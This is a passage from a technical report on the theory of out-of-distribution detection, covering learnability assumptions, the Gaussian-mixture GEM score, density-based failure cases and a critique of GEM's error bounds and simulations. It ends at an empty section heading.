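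To bound the false alarms, divide the space into $K$ cells, none more than $\tau$ across. One training example anywhere in a cell is enough for the detector to accept the whole cell. If cell $i$ has ID probability $p_i$, all $m$ examples miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^m$. The expected false-alarm rate is therefore at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i (1-p_i)^m \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i e^{-m p_i} \;\le\; \frac{K}{e\,m},$$

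because $p e^{-mp}$ is largest at $p = 1/m$.

Let the inputs lie in the unit square, with $\tau = 0.1$. Dividing each side into 15 equal parts gives 225 cells, each with a diagonal of about 0.094. The bound is 225/(2.718 × $m$), which falls to 5% at about 1,660 examples. This holds however the ID data are distributed within the square.

The 5% is an average over training sets. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof gives a bound that holds for most individual training sets, with $(K/\epsilon)\ln(K/\delta)$ examples. (The paper prints $\epsilon$ in place of $\delta$ inside the logarithm.) With 225 cells, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 99% confidence, this is about 45,000 examples. The proof is crude, and a team that tests the detector on held-out ID data can usually confirm a rate of 5% with far fewer examples.

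#### Nearest neighbours and the size of the gap

A nearest-neighbour detector that accepts an input only when its $k$-th nearest training example is within distance $\tau$ is protected against misses in the same way. Fang and colleagues state that the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues is consistent when there is a gap $\tau$ and the input space is compact (closed and bounded). Its risk then approaches the best possible as the sample grows, provided the ID classes are learnable.

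*Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) has a related result for outliers outside the ID support. With a suitable distance threshold, the detector catches all of them, and the fraction of ID inputs it flags goes to zero as the sample size $n$ grows and $k/n$ goes to zero. The result must also depend on the ID density being well behaved, because disjoint supports alone would not guarantee it.

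In practice nobody knows $\tau$, and users set the distance threshold $r$ so that the detector accepts, say, 95% of ID inputs. The detector then flags every outlier more than $r$ from the ID support, so users learn from calibration how large a gap the zero-miss guarantee requires. If $r$ is 0.3 on features of length one, the guarantee does not cover outliers closer than 0.3 to the support.

A team cannot confirm from ID data that a gap exists, but it can collect outliers and compute the distance from each to its nearest training example. If any distance is $\tau$ or less, the assumption is false. If all are larger, the assumption could still fail for kinds of outlier the team did not collect. The assumption also fails for ID distributions that cover the whole space, such as a Gaussian, because they leave no room for outliers.

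*Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (2024) weakens the condition by ignoring unlikely inputs. It defines a nearly essential support as any part of the support that holds at least $1-\epsilon$ of the probability. Two distributions with identical supports can have nearly essential supports that lie apart. The union of balls loses its guarantee under this weaker condition. If 0.1% of ID inputs fall outside the chosen part, a sample of 1,660 will include one or two of them on average, and each adds a ball that may contain outliers. Requiring several neighbours within $\tau$ prevents a single stray example from causing an outlier to be accepted.

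### Smooth densities

Outliers that resemble ID data may come arbitrarily close to them, which violates the gap assumption. Garov and Chaudhuri replace it with a limit on how quickly a density can change. A density $f$ is Hölder continuous with constants $C$ and $\gamma$ if

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le C\,|x-y|^{\gamma}$$

for all $x$ and $y$. On the number line with $\gamma = 1$ and $C = 100$, a density needs a distance of at least 0.01 to fall from 1 to 0 and the same again to recover. The gap one millionth wide in the earlier impossibility proof is therefore no longer allowed.

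If the OOD density is smooth, the learner can divide the space into small cells and accept every cell that contains a training example. The OOD density is zero at that example, so it can't be large elsewhere in the cell. The miss rate is therefore small, but it may be above zero. In the unit square with $\gamma = 1$ and $C = 20$, cells with a diagonal of 0.0025 keep the OOD density in accepted cells to at most 0.05, so the miss rate is at most 5%. This takes about 320,000 cells and, by the bound above, about 2.4 million examples for a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 1,660 examples under the gap assumption.

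If the ID density is smooth, a detector can be learned by accepting only cells that contain many training examples. A cell that touches the OOD support has zero ID density somewhere, so by smoothness its total ID probability is small. Garov and Chaudhuri set the acceptance threshold at a count that such cells are very unlikely to reach. With high probability, the detector then misses no OOD inputs, and its false alarms come from regions where ID data are sparse.

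In both versions, the distribution that has to be smooth cannot have sharp edges. The Gaussian and the exponential do not fit the theorem well, although Garov and Chaudhuri remark that most standard distributions, including these two, are smooth enough. A Gaussian cannot have a support disjoint from that of any outliers, and the exponential density jumps at zero. The constants also cannot be verified from a sample, because any finite sample is compatible with a dip in the density too narrow to notice. A team could make the ID density smooth by adding bounded random noise with a known, smooth density to the features. Outliers would then have to lie farther from the original ID features than the noise can reach, which again requires a gap.

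Sun and colleagues make a much more specific assumption in their analysis of the nearest-neighbour detector, namely that outliers are spread evenly wherever the ID density is below a cutoff. A threshold on the ID density is then a natural rule. The assumption excludes outliers that cluster around one ID class, as zebras might when horses are an ID class.

### A convex ID region

A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If the ID support is convex, it must contain the convex hull of the training sample, which is the smallest convex region that contains the examples. The learner accepts only points in this hull, so it has no misses.

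On the number line, the hull runs from the smallest example to the largest. The argument used for boxes gives an expected false-alarm rate of at most $2/(m+1)$, so 39 examples are enough to bring it down to 5%. In two dimensions the method can fail completely, as in the earlier example of ID data on a circle. If 95% of the ID probability is on the circle and the rest is spread inside it, the false-alarm rate is at least 95% for any sample size.

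Assuming that the ID distribution has a density solves this problem, because the boundary of a convex set then has probability zero. The proof uses the Tukey depth of a point, which is the smallest ID probability of any half-space containing it. The hull contains a point when every half-space containing that point also contains a training example. Half-spaces have finite VC dimension, so a large enough sample has an example in every half-space with probability above a small value $\lambda$. The hull then contains all points of depth greater than $\lambda$, and these points make up nearly all the ID probability as $\lambda$ shrinks.

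How quickly this happens depends on the distribution. If the examples come from a ring one millionth wide at the edge of a unit circle, it takes about 2,200 of them to keep the sides of the hull within the ring, even when they are perfectly spaced on the outer edge. A thinner ring needs more, so no fixed number is enough for every distribution, and the convex hull works only in the non-uniform sense. In high dimensions, probability concentrates near the edge without any special construction. For example, a uniform distribution on a ball in 512 dimensions has 99.4% of its probability in the outer 1% of the radius.

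Convexity is easier to disprove than the other assumptions. It is false if a known outlier lies inside the hull of the ID data, or if the average of two ID inputs is clearly not ID. Raw photographs violate it because the pixel average of a dog photo and a horse photo is a double exposure. For features, it is more plausible to assume that each class occupies its own convex region, in which case the detector builds a separate hull for each class.

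### Finitely many ID distributions, or densities with known limits

Fang and colleagues prove positive results for detectors chosen from a given hypothesis space. In one, the input space is bounded and the domain space contains only finitely many ID distributions, although each may come with any number of OOD distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when the compatibility condition from the refuted conjecture holds. The condition is that, for each ID distribution, a single detector can be nearly optimal on ID inputs and on every allowed kind of outlier.

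With a finite list, the learner can identify the ID distribution from enough examples and then use a detector chosen for it in advance. The excess risk can shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt{n^{1-\theta}}$ for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, where $n$ is the number of examples. When $\theta$ is close to 0, this is nearly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the excess risk takes slightly more than four times the data. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor.

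Fang and colleagues make this assumption because researchers design algorithms with a finite number of datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But a dataset is only a sample, and researchers can know which dataset they are using without knowing the distribution it came from. The assumption is more realistic for a factory that has five camera settings and has measured each one extensively. Its engineers would still need to know which outliers can occur to check compatibility.

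The other assumption is that an equal mixture of the ID and OOD distributions has density between $1/b$ and $b$ throughout a known space of finite size, such as the unit square. If the hypothesis space also contains a perfect detector and has finite Natarajan dimension (an extension of VC dimension to more than two labels), then detection is learnable at the same rate.

A simple argument for one ID class shows why limits on the density help. It uses the detector that accepts the smallest area among those that accept every training example.

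1. Suppose this detector flags a share $\epsilon$ of ID inputs. The ID density is at least $2/b$ on the ID region, so the flagged part of that region has an area of at most $b\epsilon/2$.
2. The perfect detector also accepts every training example, so the chosen detector accepts no more area than it does. The area it wrongly accepts is therefore at most $b\epsilon/2$ as well.
3. The OOD density is at most $2b$, so the miss rate is at most $2b \times b\epsilon/2 = b^2\epsilon$.

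With $b = 2$, a false-alarm rate of 1% implies a miss rate of at most 4%. The lower limit on the density means that any region without ID inputs must contain outliers, and the upper limit prevents many outliers from being concentrated in a small area. A stream of nearly identical faulty images would violate the upper limit. Nobody can estimate $b$ without outliers, and it is also hard to establish that the hypothesis space contains a perfect detector. For network-based detectors with one ID class, Fang and colleagues show that the existence of this perfect detector is necessary as well as sufficient for learnability, if the lowest risk is attainable for every allowed pair.

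A later paper, *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025), drops the two limits and instead assumes access to a reference sample that covers the inputs seen in use. In the simplest case, no region may be more than $1/\sigma$ times as probable in use as in the reference distribution. Every class of finite VC dimension $d$ is then learnable from a number of ID and reference examples that grows roughly as $d/(\epsilon\sigma)^2$. If half the reference data come from actual use, $\sigma$ is 1/2. The reference examples need no labels, but a team needs reason to believe that they cover the outliers it will meet.

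### Neural networks and finite input spaces

For detectors built from fully connected networks, including those that threshold a softmax or energy score, Fang and colleagues prove an exact condition. When the domain space contains all pairs with disjoint supports, some network architecture makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is finite, every sufficiently large architecture works. (The theorem assumes that confusing two ID classes costs no more than flagging an ID input.)

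Digital images satisfy this condition. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and each value has 256 possible levels, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images. This number is finite, but that doesn't help in practice. Another theorem in the paper shows that with one ID class, the hypothesis space must contain every possible division of the inputs into accepted and flagged ones, except perhaps the one that flags everything. The label of one image then doesn't constrain the label of any other, so the learner can only memorize. The covering bound still applies, with each possible image as its own cell, but the number of examples it gives is larger than the number of possible images.

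### From the unit square to images and features

The covering example also becomes impractical as dimensions are added. With $\tau = 0.1$, covering a ten-dimensional unit cube takes $32^{10}$ cells, or about $10^{15}$, and the bound then requires about $8 \times 10^{15}$ examples. Part of the increase occurs because the cube has a longer diagonal than the square, which makes the same gap relatively smaller. Enlarging the gap in proportion to the diagonal still leaves about $6 \times 10^{11}$ cells. For CIFAR-10 images, a gap of a tenth of the diagonal gives $10^{3072}$ cells.

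These figures are for the worst ID distribution in the cube. Only cells that can contain ID inputs count towards $K$, and real photographs occupy a tiny part of pixel space. The number of occupied cells is unknown, but the false-alarm rate on held-out data is easy to measure and shows whether the balls cover enough of the ID distribution. For raw images they probably don't, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change most of its values, and the shifted copy may be farther from the original than a picture of something else.

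Learned features can greatly reduce the number of cells. If the features of ten classes form ten clusters, each no more than $\tau$ across, then $K$ is 10 and about 74 examples bring the expected false-alarm rate to 5%, regardless of the number of dimensions. But the gap between ID examples and outliers must then exist in the features. A network that shrinks every distance by at most a factor of ten turns a gap of $\tau$ between images into one of at least $\tau/10$ between features. Ordinary classifiers have no limit on how much they shrink distances, and they are trained to ignore differences within a class, so the compression that makes the ID clusters small can also place an outlier inside one of them.

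## Building a score from a Gaussian model of the features

GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement) relies on a stronger assumption about ID data than any in the previous section. Morteza and Li assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix. The detector then needs only the class means and this matrix. With ten classes and 512 features, that is 5,120 values for the means and 131,328 for the matrix, which a team can estimate from an ordinary training set.

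### The procedure

GEM uses a trained classifier and its labelled training examples, and the classifier needs no retraining.

1. Run the $N$ training examples through the network and record each feature vector $h(x)$, which has $m$ entries, from the last hidden layer.
2. Average the feature vectors of each of the $k$ classes to get the class means $\hat u_1, \dots, \hat u_k$.
3. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ from all these differences together.
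4. For a new input, compute for each class minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, $f_j(x) = -\tfrac12 (h(x)-\hat u_j)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\hat u_j)$.
5. Combine these values into the score $\text{GEM}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{f_j(x)}$.
6. Accept the input if its score reaches a threshold, for example the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

Step 3 can fail because the covariance matrix has an inverse only if there are at least $m + k$ examples and no feature is redundant. A common fix is to add a small constant to its diagonal. Step 5 can fail because the exponentials can be too small to represent. With 512 features, $f_j$ averages about −256 for an input from class $j$, and $e^{-256}$ rounds to zero in single precision. Subtracting the largest $f_j$ before exponentiating and adding it back after taking the logarithm avoids this.

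### Why the score matches the log density

If the Gaussian assumption holds and the means and covariance are exact, the density of class $j$ at $h(x)$ is $e^{f_j(x)}/\beta$. Here $\beta = \sqrt{(2\pi)^m |\Sigma|}$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1, and it is the same for every class because the classes share one covariance matrix. If the classes are also equally common, the density of all ID features is the average of the class densities:

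$$p(x) = \frac{1}{k\beta}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{f_j(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log p(x) = \text{GEM}(x) - \log(k\beta).$$

The score and the log density therefore differ by a constant, so they rank inputs in the same order. Accepting inputs with density at least $\lambda$ is the same as accepting those with a GEM score of at least $\log(k\beta\lambda)$. This is Lemma 1 in the paper for Gaussian inputs and Lemma 2 for Gaussian features. A user who sets the threshold from held-out scores doesn't need to compute $\beta$.

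For classes of unequal frequency, Morteza and Li multiply each exponential by the share $w_j$ of its class:

$$\text{GEM}^w(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, e^{f_j(x)}.$$

The weighted score matches the density again, but it can be a poor choice. Suppose there is one feature and two widely separated classes, which make up 99% and 1% of ID inputs. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the weighted score flags every input from the rare class, because even the centre of that class has a density below the threshold. The unweighted score flags about 5% of each class. It is therefore the better choice when the rare class matters, even though it doesn't match the density.

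### Softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores in the same model

Morteza and Li illustrate how the scores differ using an example with one feature and two equally common classes, which have means 2 and −2 and variance 1. The table shows the scores at three points.

| | $x = 0$ | $x = 2$ | $x = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID density | 0.054 | 0.20 | 0.00007 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.50 | 0.9997 | 1.0000 |
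| Energy score from linear logits | −1.31 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Mahalanobis score | −4 | 0 | −16 |
| GEM | −1.31 | 0.00 | −8.00 |

At $x = 6$, the density is about 3,000 times lower than at the centre of a class. The values of $f_j$ are −8 for the class at 2 and −32 for the class at −2, so the softmax gives the nearer class a probability of $e^{-8}/(e^{-8}+e^{-32})$, which is only about $4 \times 10^{-11}$ below 1. The probability is this high because the softmax measures how much better one class fits than the other, and although both fit badly at $x = 6$, the class at −2 fits far worse.

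The energy score has a different problem. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the score but not the class probabilities, so training a classifier determines only the differences between logits. In the Gaussian model, logits that are linear in the features give exactly the right class probabilities, but their energy score equals $\text{GEM}(x) + \tfrac12 h(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} h(x)$. The extra term grows with distance from the origin and, in the example, outweighs the fall in density. Most classifiers end in a linear layer, so their energy score is also a log-sum-exp of linear functions. Such a function is convex, so it cannot fall in every direction the way the log density of a Gaussian mixture does. The energy score may still separate real outliers well if their features lie where it is low.

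The Mahalanobis score is much closer to GEM. Half of it equals the largest $f_j$, and GEM is higher than this by between 0 and $\log k$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred. The difference is greatest at points equally far from all the class means. For example, $x = 0$ and $x = 4$ are both 2 away from the nearest mean and have the same Mahalanobis score, but the density at 0 is twice as high because both classes contribute. The Mahalanobis score therefore does not match the density, as Lemma 3 in the paper states. With 512 features, half the squared distance to the class mean has a standard deviation of 16 across ID inputs, so a difference of 2.3 rarely changes a decision. On real benchmarks, the two scores performed almost identically.

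### What "optimal" means in the paper

Morteza and Li call GEM optimal because it reproduces their ideal detector, the density level set. They treat this ideal as natural but do not prove that it misses the fewest outliers.

Whether thresholding the ID density is optimal depends on how the outliers are distributed. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector that misses the fewest outliers at a given false-alarm rate thresholds the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) uses this lemma to show that thresholding the ID density gives the best possible AUROC if the outliers are spread uniformly. The OOD density is then constant, so the ratio ranks inputs exactly as the ID density does. Gaussian features can take any value, and no uniform distribution covers an infinite space,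 so the result applies to them only if inputs are limited to a finite region.

The one-dimensional example shows how much this assumption matters. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, GEM accepts every input between −3.64 and 3.64. The softmax and energy scores both increase with distance from 0 here, so detectors based on them flag only inputs between −0.43 and 0.43.

| Outliers | Miss rate of GEM | Miss rate of softmax and energy scores |
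|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −20 and 20 | 18% | 98% |
| Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 | 99.97% | 67% |

GEM does worse on the Gaussian outliers than flagging 5% of inputs at random. No detector with the same false-alarm rate can beat the energy score on these outliers, for any number of features and classes. When outliers are Gaussian with the ID covariance and centred at the origin, the logarithm of the optimal ratio is the energy score from linear logits minus $\log k$. Morteza and Li simulate outliers of exactly this kind, so the energy score, which they present as misaligned with the density, is optimal in their simulations.

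### Outliers in regions of high density

The best-known objection to using density as a criterion comes from work on generative models, which learn the distribution of the images themselves. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that maps images invertibly to Gaussian noise and so assigns each image an exact density. On average, it gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers, a dataset it was not trained on, than to CIFAR-10 test images. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the test images 3.46, where a lower number means a higher density. Two other families of generative model also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods, but a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

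Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute the failure to flows mainly learning correlations between neighbouring pixels instead of the content of the image. But a density-based score, including GEM, can fail in the same way even when its density is exactly right. Suppose there is one ID class, with 512 independent features that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outliers have the same mean but half the standard deviation. GEM scores average −256 for ID inputs and −64 for outliers. Nearly every outlier scores higher than nearly every ID input, so the AUROC is almost 0.

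Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that explains such cases. For an ID distribution $P$, an OOD distribution $Q$ and a model $P_\theta$ with density $p_\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta] = D(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - D(P\,\|\,P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

The divergence $D$ measures how far the model is from a distribution and is zero when they are equal. The entropy $H$ is larger for more spread-out distributions. In the example, the model is exact, so $D(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$ is zero. The outliers' divergence from the model adds 163 and their lower entropy subtracts 355, so the difference between the two average scores is −192.

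Kim and Yoon raise the entropy of outliers by adding noise to each test image, with more noise for images whose features are less similar to stored ID features. The method worked about as well when the flow received the noise without the image. This suggests that detection depends mostly on the similarity measure, and that the flow's output mainly reflects the amount of noise. Their theorems give lower bounds on the difference in average log-likelihood, so they do not bound the miss rate.

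A simpler remedy is to flag unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. The typical set of a distribution contains the inputs whose log density is close to average. In high dimensions it holds nearly all the probability but often excludes the point of highest density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) builds a test on this fact, and *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) proposes another. Such a test would catch the outliers in the 512-feature example, but it cannot help when outliers have about the same log densities as ID inputs. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and celebrity faces as outliers, Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.42 for a typicality test, which is worse than guessing.

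### Small errors in an estimated density

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, defend the density criterion and attribute its failures to the models. They argue that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce an image of a house number, so its density there is zero and a perfect model would separate CIFAR-10 perfectly from a dataset of house numbers.

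A very small error in a density model is enough to reverse the ranking of ID inputs and outliers. Suppose ID inputs are uniform over 1,000,000 possible images and outliers are uniform over 100 others. A model spreads 0.01% of its probability equally over the outliers and the rest equally over the ID images. Each outlier then has probability $10^{-6}$, slightly more than any ID image, so the AUROC is 0. Yet the average log-likelihood of ID images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156. Neither a good likelihood on held-out data nor a proof that the model is close to the ID distribution in average log-likelihood therefore shows that a density model can detect outliers.

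GEM is too simple to place a separate peak on a small group of outliers, so it cannot make this error. Its errors come from features that are not Gaussian. The defence based on zero density does not apply to GEM, because a Gaussian mixture has positive density everywhere.

When ID and OOD data overlap, a wrong density can work better than the true one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by treating a trained Glow model as the true distribution, so they knew its density exactly. With celebrity faces as outliers, this density had an AUROC of 0.96, while the density of a second model, partly trained on samples from the first, reached 0.98.

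### Densities depend on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that whether an input is an outlier should not depend on how one writes it down. Densities do depend on this. If $z = g(x)$ is an invertible change of coordinates, then

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|\det J_g(x)|},$$

where the denominator, the Jacobian determinant, measures how much $g$ stretches volume near $x$. Stretching a region lowers its density and compressing it raises the density.

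In the one-dimensional example, let $z$ be the share of ID inputs that lie below $x$. The points 0 and 6 become 0.5 and 0.99998, and ID inputs are now uniform between 0 and 1. This change loses no information, but every point now has the same density, so a density threshold can only accept all of them or none. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the points by density, provided the ID density is positive everywhere on a convex space.

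GEM gives the same scores after any invertible linear change of the features, because Mahalanobis distances stay the same. Nonlinear changes, such as rescaling every feature vector to length one, can change the ranking. A second result of Le Lan and Dinh shows that checking which features are Gaussian cannot identify the right coordinates. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can exchange the densities of two chosen points and leave the distribution as a whole unchanged. For one Gaussian class, Lemma 2 then holds exactly before and after the change, but the change reverses GEM's ranking of the two points.

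Zhang and colleagues reply that an outlier with zero in-distribution density has zero density in every coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere, and that nobody knows in general whether outliers lie outside the in-distribution support.

They suggest scoring inputs by the ratio of the ID density to a background density that represents the expected outliers. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio. The user must specify the background, but GEM users also choose one implicitly, because thresholding the density alone is the same as assuming a uniform background. Outliers that are uniform in one layer's features are generally not uniform in another's, so choosing the layer is an assumption about the outliers that cannot be checked with ID data.

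### Recent tests based on learned densities

Work from 2025 and 2026 has returned to density scores, mostly on features. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into data and can also estimate a density. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10 images, it gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, as earlier models had. It mostly gave CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood when it was trained on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier instead.

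Detection performance depended heavily on the choice of features. With ImageNet photographs as ID data, Ding and colleagues used four collections of outliers to compare encoders that had been trained without labels. The density score had an average AUROC of 93% with features from the encoder DINOv2 and 64% with features from another encoder, MAE. On one collection, its AUROC with MAE features was 41%. The nearest-neighbour score similarly averaged 93% and 67%, so a more flexible density model did not make up for poor features.

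Järve and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on classifier features. Its AUROC was 0.87 with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, and 0.73 when the two were swapped.

Density scores also do well on tabular data, which usually has fewer dimensions and weaker correlations than images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared a normalizing flow with 13 other detectors on 47 datasets. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.86, and reversed rankings were rare. They counted a reversal only when many other detectors did clearly better, which excluded a dataset on which the flow's AUROC was below 0.5 but most other detectors also failed.

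Other tests use more information than a single density. If GEM's model is exact, subtracting the right class mean and rescaling by the covariance turns an ID feature vector into $m$ independent standard Gaussian values. GEM uses only the sum of their squares. A vector in which every value is 1 therefore gets a typical ID score, because its sum of squares equals the ID average, even though independent Gaussian values would not all be equal.

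Bomatter and colleagues test for such patterns in their method, Signal in the Noise. They run a flow backwards to turn an image into noise, which is 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. If the flow is perfect, the numbers from an ID image should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The method computes one statistic that compares their distribution with the Gaussian curve and another that measures regular patterns in their order. It then ranks each statistic against its values for held-out ID images and uses the rank that more strongly suggests the image is OOD.

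With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as outliers, the method's AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.11 for the likelihood from the same flow. With celebrity faces as outliers, the method's AUROC was only 0.67. The method also flags some CIFAR-10 images with large plain backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn these areas into Gaussian noise. Calibration on ID images still limits the overall false-alarm rate, but a poor flow makes the method miss more outliers.

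*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole batches of inputs. It uses a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds a distribution from many simpler ones. The test compares likelihoods at all the nodes of the circuit instead of only the final value.

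## Reading the error bounds for the Gaussian score

To study how often the detector errs, which GEM's match with the log density does not show, Morteza and Li add an assumption about the outliers. The ID features still come from $k$ equally common Gaussian classes with a shared covariance $\Sigma$, and the outliers come from one further Gaussian with the same covariance and its own mean, $\mu_{\text{out}}$. The analysis treats the class means and $\Sigma$ as known, so it ignores estimation error. Theorem 1 bounds average scores. Bounding the miss rate takes a further step, which works in two dimensions but fails in 512.

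### The two bounds in Theorem 1

The theorem uses GEM without its logarithm,

$$\text{ES}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-\frac12 d_M(x,\mu_i)^2},$$

where $d_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance and $\mu_i$ is the mean of class $i$. Removing the logarithm doesn't change the ranking of inputs. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the score lies between 0 and $k$. Let $\alpha_i$ be half the distance between $\mu_i$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$. The first bound limits the average score of outliers:

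$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\text{ES}(x)] \le \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(P_{\text{out}}\big(d_M(x,\mu_{\text{out}}) \ge \alpha_i\big) + e^{-\alpha_i^2/2}\Big).$$

The proof splits outliers by their distance from their mean, $\mu_{\text{out}}$. An outlier within $\alpha_i$ of $\mu_{\text{out}}$ is at least $\alpha_i$ from $\mu_i$, by the triangle inequality, so its $i$-th term is at most $e^{-\alpha_i^2/2}$. For all other outliers, the proof bounds the term by 1.

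The second bound concerns the difference $D$ between the average scores of ID inputs and outliers:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\text{ES}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\text{ES}(x)] \le \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i.$$

This bound is an upper limit on the separation, so it cannot certify that a detector works. With one class, it also gives no information once the means are 2 or more apart, because $D$ cannot exceed 1. The appendix has a version for larger distances, $D \le k - \frac12\sum_i e^{-2\alpha_i^2}$, which is also an upper limit.

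More usefully, the proof of the second bound shows that the probability of any region differs by at most the average of the $\alpha_i$ between the ID and OOD distributions. Because the region can be the one that a detector accepts, this result limits every possible score, not only GEM. If every class mean is 0.2 from $\mu_{\text{out}}$, the average is 0.1, so any detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts at least 85% of outliers.

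### Distance, number of classes and dimension

Morteza and Li draw three conclusions from their analysis: detection improves with the distance between outliers and classes, and gets worse with more classes and with more dimensions. An exact formula for the average score, which the paper does not give, helps in checking them. If an input's distribution has its mean at distance $\gamma$ from a class mean, the average of that class's term is

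$$A_\gamma = 2^{-d/2}\, e^{-\gamma^2/4},$$

where $d$ is the number of features.

Corollary 1 states that the first bound goes to zero as the outliers move farther away. This conclusion is right, but the printed bound is false because it uses the full distance where the theorem uses half. With two features, one class and a distance of 6, the printed bound on the average outlier score is $3 \times 10^{-8}$, while the exact average is $6 \times 10^{-5}$.

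For the number of classes, the paper assumes a symmetrical arrangement. Every class mean is at distance $r$ from $\mu_{\text{out}}$, and any two class means are $\sqrt2\,r$ apart. Proposition 2 states that

$$D = A_0 - A_r + (k-1)\big(A_{\sqrt2\,r} - A_r\big).$$

The last bracket is negative, so $D$ falls as $k$ grows. Substituting the exact averages, with $a = e^{-r^2/4}$, gives $D = 2^{-d/2}(1-a)\big(1-(k-1)a\big)$. With 100 classes, $D$ is negative whenever $r$ is below about 4.3. Outliers in the middle of the classes then score higher on average than ID inputs.

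In this arrangement, each added class is as close to the outliers as the existing ones. Adding a class far from the outliers and from all other classes would barely change the miss rate.

Detection gets harder as the dimension $d$ grows because the squared distances vary more. With one class, the squared distance to the class mean averages $d$ for ID inputs and $d + r^2$ for outliers. The difference stays at $r^2$, while the standard deviation for ID inputs is $\sqrt{2d}$. For $r = 10$, the difference is 100 and the standard deviation is 14 with 100 features, 32 with 512 and 45 with 1,000. The paper has no theorem about the effect of dimension. It argues informally that the squared distance of an outlier from its own mean averages $d$, so outliers spread farther out as $d$ grows and the detector may accept some of them. That spread alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because ID inputs spread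 out from their class means in the same way.

### The simulations

Morteza and Li tested the three conclusions on simulated Gaussian data in the same symmetrical arrangement. The covariance was the identity matrix and the outliers were centred at the origin. Each class mean was $r$ times a unit vector, and no two of these vectors had a non-zero entry in the same position. By default there were 512 features and either 10 or 100 classes, with 20,000 ID samples in total. Each curve shows the miss rate, averaged over five runs, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

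| What varied | What stayed fixed | Effect on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $r$, from 0 to 20 | 512 features | Fell with distance. It was higher for 100 classes than for 10, but the two curves met at large distances |
| Features, from 100 to 1,000 | $r = 10$ | Rose with the number of features, and was higher for 100 classes |
| Classes, from 10 to 100 | $r = 10$, 512 features | Rose with the number of classes |

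The paper presents these results as confirming its guarantees. They agree with the theory on the direction of each effect, but $D$ does not predict the size. At $r = 10$ with 512 features, a normal approximation calculated for this report gives a miss rate of about 33% for 10 classes and 57% for 100. That change in the number of classes lowers $D$ by only about one part in 800 million. Average scores also do not show the effect of dimension. With one class, the average score of outliers is $e^{-r^2/4}$ times that of ID inputs for any number of features.

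Morteza and Li also connect the simulations with their image benchmarks, where GEM missed an average of 37% of outliers with CIFAR-10 as ID data and 57% with CIFAR-100. These two cases differ in more than the number of classes, because the CIFAR-100 classifier also misclassified 24% of its own test images, compared with 5% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. A single distance doesn't describe all the outliers either. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, GEM missed 33% of resized images from the scene collection LSUN and 98% of cropped ones.

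### From an average score to a miss rate

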